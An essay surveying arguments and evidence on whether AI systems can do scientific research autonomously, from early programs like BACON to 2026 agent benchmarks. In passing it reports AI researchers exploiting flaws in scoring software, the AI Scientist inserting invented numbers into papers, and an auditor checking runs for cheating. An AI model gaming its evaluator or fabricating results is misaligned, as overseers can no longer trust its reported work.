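Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need”*, replies that a language model can express an unpopular view if asked. When he told Claude 3 Sonnet, an early model from Anthropic, to answer as a creative scientist, it suggested that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. This is a weak example because producing unlikely ideas is far easier than picking out the few worth testing.

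Hunter's point about experiments is better. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on the world cannot learn anything new about it. But he argues that an experiment is a series of actions, and that a machine that can learn which word should come next may also learn which action should. Felin and Holweg's argument would then apply only to machines that read without running their own experiments.

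*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes ideas from machines that experts did not expect, including quantum optics experiments that seemed impossible at first and a surprising way of controlling a fusion reactor. It also warns that an automated researcher may find it easier to exploit a flaw in the software that scores its work than to do the research honestly. The paper says that human experts are currently needed to tell breakthroughs from such exploits, among other things, but it does not claim that they always will be.

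The best evidence for Felin and Holweg's argument comes from a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026). The scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints were asked to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 replied. The simpler models all produced similar ideas, while models that reason at length before answering covered a wider range. No model proposed a null hypothesis, meaning that some effect does not exist, unless someone asked for one, whereas people propose them more freely.

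That is a weakness, because many good experiments show that something has no effect. But the scientists in the survey were cautious too, preferring ideas that resembled their own and caring more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Training also reduced some of the models' faults. AI systems agreed only weakly with the experts when judging the ideas, but after Evans and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, its judgements were about as consistent with the experts' as those of human peer reviewers. The study's title refers to "contemporary" AI, and its results do not support a claim about all future machines.

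### What scientists learn by talking

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, has spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. He argues that intelligence belongs to groups more than to individual brains, just as English belongs to the people who speak it. In a magazine essay, Collins (2026), in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, accepts that machines can make discoveries when the data are clean or the rules are fixed. His examples include chess, mathematics and the shapes of proteins. He thinks other kinds of research are different:

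1. At the frontier, scientists have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, and they need new language to do it.
2. They reach agreement largely by talking, in small groups whose members share knowledge that nobody has written down.
3. Language models learn from written text and do not belong to these groups.
4. So they cannot do frontier science.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of unwritten knowledge. In the early days of one type of carbon dioxide laser, scientists who worked from a circuit diagram usually put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. That kept the wire short, and they could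 build a working laser without knowing why the length mattered.

A machine with only the diagram would probably have failed too. But whoever built the first working laser had no successful group to copy. A machine that could build lasers and try different arrangements might discover the short wire as that first builder did.

Collins also sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional, but they decided not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the citations were circular, and the paper resembled many others by people who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements by spending time with other physicists.

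A program could look up much of this information. Collins and Thorne object that if a machine judged papers by their statistical resemblance to accepted work, it would reject every radical idea. But physicists who ignore people they have never heard of also risk missing radical ideas, and one admitted that he might be "missing an unknown Einstein".

Collins and Thorne leave open the possibility that machines will one day join these conversations. They can imagine engineers placing a language model among physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did, although the model would first need general training in physics, which Collins never had. They consider it dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled speech, but they don't call it impossible. They also say future developments could overtake their arguments. When Collins asks whether anyone can build a machine that mimics human intelligence,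 he answers "Not yet". The magazine's introduction to his essay makes a much bolder claim, that AI can "never" make a genuine discovery without taking part in a scientific community.

Collins and Thorne make a stronger claim, that language models seem to get cleverer only because people write more for them to learn from or correct them by hand. They cite an altered version of a well-known probability puzzle, for which the usual answer is wrong. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, and later models got it right after people had discussed it online. Their explanation is plausible for that puzzle, but it cannot account for the conjectures that models proved in 2026, because nobody had written down a proof of them. Collins would say that mathematics has fixed rules. That is true, but the models' improvement at mathematics still shows that they can do more than repeat what people have written.

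It is also unclear why a machine would have to belong to a scientific community to change that community's language. Professional Go players have studied the moves of Go programs and adopted some of them without treating the programs as colleagues, and scientists could adopt useful concepts from machines in the same way. A group of machines could also develop its own terms. Whether that group would be a scientific community depends partly on how "scientific community" is defined.

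### Would it still be science?

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella argued in 2026 that science depends on human goals and on a life that people share. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Research is science only if it belongs to a human practice that serves human goals.
2. Machines do not share human life, and they have no such goals of their own.
3. So machines cannot do science by themselves.

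This conclusion could mean that machines working alone will fail to find new laws, medicines or materials. A machine that found them on its own would refute that claim. The conclusion could also mean that machines may find all of these, but that their work would not count as science. No result could refute this second claim, because it is a definition.

An imaginary case can help show which claim a sceptic is making. Suppose someone gives a machine a laboratory and tells it to reduce deaths from malaria, and it chooses its own questions, runs the experiments and produces a vaccine that works. A sceptic who says this could never happen is making a claim about what machines can achieve, while one who says it might happen but would not be science is defining the word "science".

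The argument from human goals is a weak reason to expect a limit on the results machines can produce, because one person can give a goal to another. Governments and charities decide to fight malaria, and the scientists they pay choose the detailed questions. Those scientists are still credited with the research, even though someone else set the goal. A machine does need to know what people care about, and it may misjudge this, but so may a scientist. The argument does not show that only someone who lives a human life could know this well enough.

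The definition is reasonable but optional. The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker addresses the same difficulty in *The Death Of The Scientist* (2025). According to its summary, whether AI will kill science depends on "something no one knows", namely what science is. The answer changes depending on whether "science" means a body of reliable knowledge or a human activity.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the main tasks of science. They still want people to lead research, because they think one of its essential aims is for people to understand the world, together and over generations, and to use that understanding for their own ends.

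They propose two conditions for handing a task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, people who can be held responsible must decide which questions matter and what the answers mean. The table shows how they apply these conditions.

| Part of research | What AI may do | What people should keep |
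|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | The choice, with a named person responsible for it |
| Choosing a method | Suggest and criticise methods | Enough understanding to judge whether the method fits |
| Doing the work | Depends on the field: much in mathematics, little in ethnography | The skills, which beginners should learn without AI |
| Checking the result | Nearly everything | Understanding of any error that changes the result |
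| Interpreting the result | Offer other readings | The final judgement |
| Reviewing others' papers | Check statistics, code and references | Judgement of the main argument |

All these rules concern what people should let machines do. Heidari and Mohseni say their argument will still hold as the technology improves, because none of the rules depends on machines being unable to perform a task.

If the aim of science is for people to understand, then at least some people have to do the understanding, and no machine can do it for them. In the same way, a machine can lift any weight in a gym, but it cannot make the members stronger by lifting the weights for them. This limit applies to every possible machine because it follows from the aim itself, so it does not restrict what machines can find out.

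If computers had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but mathematicians had yet to digest it, Heidari and Mohseni would call the proof "verified" but not yet "understood". They want papers to label results in this way, and funders to pay people to explain the important ones.

Heidari and Mohseni do not want to hold back useful results until then. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium, a psychiatric drug, in the same way. If speed would save many lives, Heidari and Mohseni would even let AI both carry out and interpret the research, provided that the people affected or their representatives agree democratically and the results get priority for later study. They admit that, under their rules, money spent on understanding a treatment that works cannot be spent on finding the next one.

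They argue for human control over the choice of research questions by comparing research with an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voters. Likewise, a machine might choose exactly the questions that the public would have chosen, but the choice would not be the public's. This is a good reason for people to keep the decision, but in making this argument they grant that a machine could make the same choice, and perhaps a better one.

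One of their reasons does concern results. An AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field or pursue its own aims, so they argue that people who understand the subject have to check it until someone can independently confirm that it is reliable. This is sensible advice for now, but it does not establish a permanent need for human scientists, because they accept that the reason would be weaker if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their aims.

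Their own paper is an example of how the labour can be divided. Heidari says in a statement that she wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude then suggested basing the framework on a single principle, identified four of the main objections, and supplied most of the wording for the central definition and the two conditions. Heidari decided what to accept and edited the drafts. By the paper's standards this is human-led research because she and Mohseni can explain and defend it, although it would look different if judged only by which parts a machine was able to write.

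Heidari and Mohseni's proposal would also have little point if machines could never do science without people, because there would be nothing for its rules to prevent. A person can agree with them, or with Buccella, about what science is for and still expect machines to do every step of it. Even if research by machines is by definition not science, it does not follow that machines working alone will fail to find the vaccine.

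## How much of scientific research machines now do

Machines now take part in every step of research. In mathematics and AI development they sometimes produce a finished result from a short instruction without help, but people still choose most of the questions and do most of the laboratory work. How strongly a machine's success counts against sceptics depends partly on what people prepared beforehand, and people prepared nearly everything for the first discovery programs.

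### BACON and Adam

Herbert Simon viewed discovery as a search, and he applied that view in BACON, a program he developed in the late 1970s and 1980s with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. BACON looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

BACON could rediscover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. It needs only two rules to do this. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. The table shows these rules applied to three planets, with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

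| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 |
| P | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

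BACON's programmers chose the two quantities, supplied accurate values and wrote the rules, whereas Johannes Kepler had to pick out those quantities from everything else people knew about the planets.

Ross King led the team that built Adam, a robot scientist that studied which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. The team published its main results in 2009. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles. He is not a neutral judge of his own project, but Adam did complete the cycle. People supplied the background biology, chose the organism and the kind of question, and built the laboratory.

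By 2009 a machine had formed a hypothesis, tested it physically and changed its estimate of the answer. At least some machines can therefore do each of these steps, though a sceptic can still argue that they do so only in narrow fields that people have prepared.

### The AI Scientist

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, which used language models instead of hand-written logic. It proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, analysed the results, wrote a paper and reviewed it. People gave it working code for a small experiment to start from.

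The next year Sakana submitted three papers by a second version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conferences do, so this was a modest success. Joeran Beel and two colleagues independently evaluated the first version and found that coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, some of its papers contained invented numbers, and it described well-known techniques as new.

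*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests that last weakness in several systems. Human annotators compared 45 research ideas with the abstracts of related papers and judged 28 new and 17 not new. The first AI Scientist's automatic novelty check rejected 11 from each group, or 65% of the old ideas and 39% of the new ones. The second version rejected 59% of the old and 50% of the new, so its verdicts had almost no relation to whether an idea was new. The sample was unusually hard, since 20 of the ideas were included because other automatic checks had rejected them. Experts also often disagree about novelty.

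### Choosing a question

Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, have come close to letting machines choose the research question (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). They gave groups of coding agents (language models that use software tools in a loop) a scope as narrow as one topic or as wide as a whole field. They told the agents to make real progress and not to stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

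The agents chose their own problems within fields that people had picked. Much of the output looks like the small advances that make up most of a working scientist's publications. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked part of it and found no major scientific error, though some of the output may not be new.

This is weaker evidence about important questions than about ordinary ones. King is very optimistic about automation but still thinks people are better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. That view is hard to test because it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

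Using AI may also affect which questions people choose. In the position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of the difference in output but not the narrower range of topics.

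The main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in batteries. A program can propose materials with whatever property its users specify, but someone still has to decide whether the real obstacle is how well the material conducts, how long it lasts or how easily a factory can make it.

### Forming a hypothesis

In the largest test of this step, 6,749 scientists judged machine-made ideas based on their own papers. The latest account of the survey is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own, but even these models seldom proposed that an effect was absent.

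Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from the scientific literature, since journals seldom publish negative results and laboratories rarely write down what failed. Better records might therefore help. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a program on their unpublished failures. The program did better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions that would produce new compounds.

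Asking several models for ideas, rather than one, adds only a little variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models papers on materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. They scored variety by counting near-duplicates as less than one idea each. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 different ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. This is consistent with the survey, which compared models with people, while Bisht and colleagues compared models with one another. One model's ideas can be as varied as those of a group of scientists and still overlap heavily with another model's.

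Models are also poor judges of ideas without special training. When asked which of two hypotheses experts had rated higher, the best existing scoring models did no better than chance. The small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings correctly picked the biology hypothesis rated more novel 69% of the time. Independent conference reviewers agree on about 61% of such comparisons, though those comparisons involve other papers and fields.

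The survey has limits that could bias its results in either direction. The scientists knew that the ideas came from AI, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas regardless of how highly they rated them. The survey also tested general-purpose models that answered once, not systems that criticise and improve their own proposals.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement in November and complained of "AI slop". They attributed the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra to people, but said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

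### Designing the experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built *TasteVal* to measure how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It has eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The participant then plans the next experiment, until they have used 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

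The score compares how much computing the best human and a model need to reach the same result. If the human needs 20 hours on the chip and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two try each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

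The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. But the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching a good human result.

TasteVal is strong evidence against the view that experimental design needs a human. It does not measure how well models choose problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose them all. They deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. The experts also had to plan without AI, so the test does not show whether an expert working with a model would beat the model alone.

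### Running it on a computer

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks assigned by the company's staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long OpenAI estimates a person would have needed.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
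|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents always finished 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, for example, an increase in easy tasks from 26% to 72% of the total would raise the success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A change in tasks could also have lowered the success rate, because people tend to delegate harder work to an agent they have come to trust. Such a large shift towards easy tasks in seven months seems unlikely, and models improved quickly on TasteVal's fixed tasks, so much of the rise probably reflects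 better agents.

A research project also needs many tasks to go right. If it consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five succeed is

0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

If each task succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 90% success rate per task has a 59% chance of completing five in a row. Real projects are less fragile because an agent can try again when someone notices a failure. But an agent that finishes nearly half its tasks may still be far from completing a project alone. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which The Rundown AI describes as handling well-defined tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

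### Running it in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments are harder to automate. Bisht and colleagues point out that the strongest demonstrations of AI in the natural sciences still take place mostly on computers. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. By the time of publication, other researchers had independently made 736 of them, or about 0.03%. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this figure is not a success rate. But two materials scientists who assessed the proposed crystals found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

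The same problem arises with batteries. It takes hours to compute whether a material is likely to be stable, but making it can take months. An experienced chemist knows which published recipes need adjustments that nobody wrote down, and which suppliers' ingredients behave differently. A model trained only on published papers lacks this knowledge, just as it would have lacked the trick for mounting the capacitor in Collins's laser example.

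Robots can already do some of this work. King's second robot, Eve, screened chemicals as possible drugs and used each round of results to choose what to test next. Later "self-driving laboratories" do the same in chemistry and materials science. Each works within a field its builders defined, and a robot that handles liquids well may not be able to grow a crystal or repair its own equipment.

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents produced results in five areas where a computer or a proof could test them. In the sixth, they could only propose laboratory experiments, which no one has yet run.

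### Interpreting the result

Current agents are weak at interpretation. Bisht and colleagues cite tests by Ríos-García and colleagues that covered more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and changed their conclusions in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of cases.

Suppose an agent thinks a hypothesis is 80% likely, and then gets a result that it would see 10% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 60% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule the probability should fall to

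(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4, or 40%.

An agent that still treats the hypothesis as 80% likely has wasted the experiment. Adam avoided this mistake because its builders programmed it to revise its probabilities, but it could do so only for hypotheses written in its own logical language. A language model can discuss any hypothesis but may fail to revise the probability it gives that hypothesis. These are faults of two designs, and an engineer might combine the strengths of both. Bisht and colleagues suggest giving agents a lasting record of their hypotheses and updating the probability of each after every new result.

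They also doubt that a model trained on the existing literature would take a strange result seriously. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for crystals. The theorem assumes that a crystal repeats at regular intervals, and Shechtman's did not. He received the Nobel Prize 29 years later. A model might well have dismissed the pattern as an error, but many of his colleagues, who had also learned from the literature, did the same for years.

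### Checking

Checking is easiest to automate in mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a formal proof. Most of science has no equivalent. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents wrote in weeks.

A survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech found that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Among scientists whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

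Models can help with checking, but they are poor independent judges of one another. Bao and colleagues found that language models rated machine-made hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The models also gave most ideas fairly good marks, even when told to use the whole scale, so their ratings are little help to someone with too much to read.

TasteVal used a more promising arrangement. An AI auditor with access to all the records searched each run for cheating, such as training on data reserved for testing, and people confirmed every case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models. People did not have to read everything, but they had to trust the auditor about the runs it did not flag.

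### More than scale

Bisht and colleagues draw several of these weaknesses together into an argument against simply building larger versions of today's systems:

1. People choose the problem before the system starts, and tend to choose one that suits the tool.
2. Models learn from published papers, which leave out failures and practical know-how. More papers of the same kind will not supply them.
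3. Developers then train models to give answers that people like, which pushes them towards the consensus.
4. Most tests reward a single correct prediction, and results from the laboratory seldom return to correct the model.
5. So larger models and better supporting software will not be enough for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences.

They write that "we do not claim that AI scientists are impossible", and they do not dispute that machines can work autonomously in mathematics. Their remedies include training on scientific simulations, recording laboratory work on video, publishing failed experiments, and registering every machine-made hypothesis before anyone tests it.

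The second step is the strongest, since a machine can't learn from reading what nobody wrote down. It could still learn some of it by doing its own experiments, as people do. The third step is weaker, because developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, and in the survey the reasoning models were as varied as human authors.

They also cite a finding from Ríos-García and colleagues that the choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success between agents, and the software around it for only 1.5%. This supports their view that better software will not fix the problem, but it also suggests that better models would help a great deal. Experiments can settle the real disagreement, which is whether those models will need new kinds of training or only more of the present kind.

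### What a slow tenth does to the whole

Even very fast machines speed up research only as much as its slowest steps allow. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 go on reading, programming and analysis and 10 on waiting for an experiment. If machines do the first part 100 times faster, the project takes

90/100 + 10 = 10.9 weeks,

so it is about nine times faster, not 100. In general, if machines speed up a share p of the work by a factor s and leave the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

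1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows the limit when the accelerated part takes no time at all.

| Share of work accelerated | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, weighted by the time people would have needed. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. By the formula, if that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work would have gone 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The two figures measure different things, but if both are roughly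 right, Claude is probably also speeding up work that people lead.

Better planning can shrink the slow part, which the formula assumes is fixed. If a machine needed 2.3 times fewer experiments, as Opus 5.5 did in effect on TasteVal, the 10 weeks of waiting would fall to 4.3 and the whole project would be 19 times faster. Nobody has shown such a gain in a laboratory. A laboratory can also produce more results a year by running many projects at once, though each project still takes as long as before.

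Some experiments will take just as long when machines run them. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, and yeast grew no faster in Adam's experiments than it does in a student's. These delays limit the pace of science, but they don't require a person, so they don't show that full automation is impossible. For that, the last tenth of the work would have to include something no machine can ever do. Machines could even do every step at the speed people do now, which would automate science completely without making it any faster.
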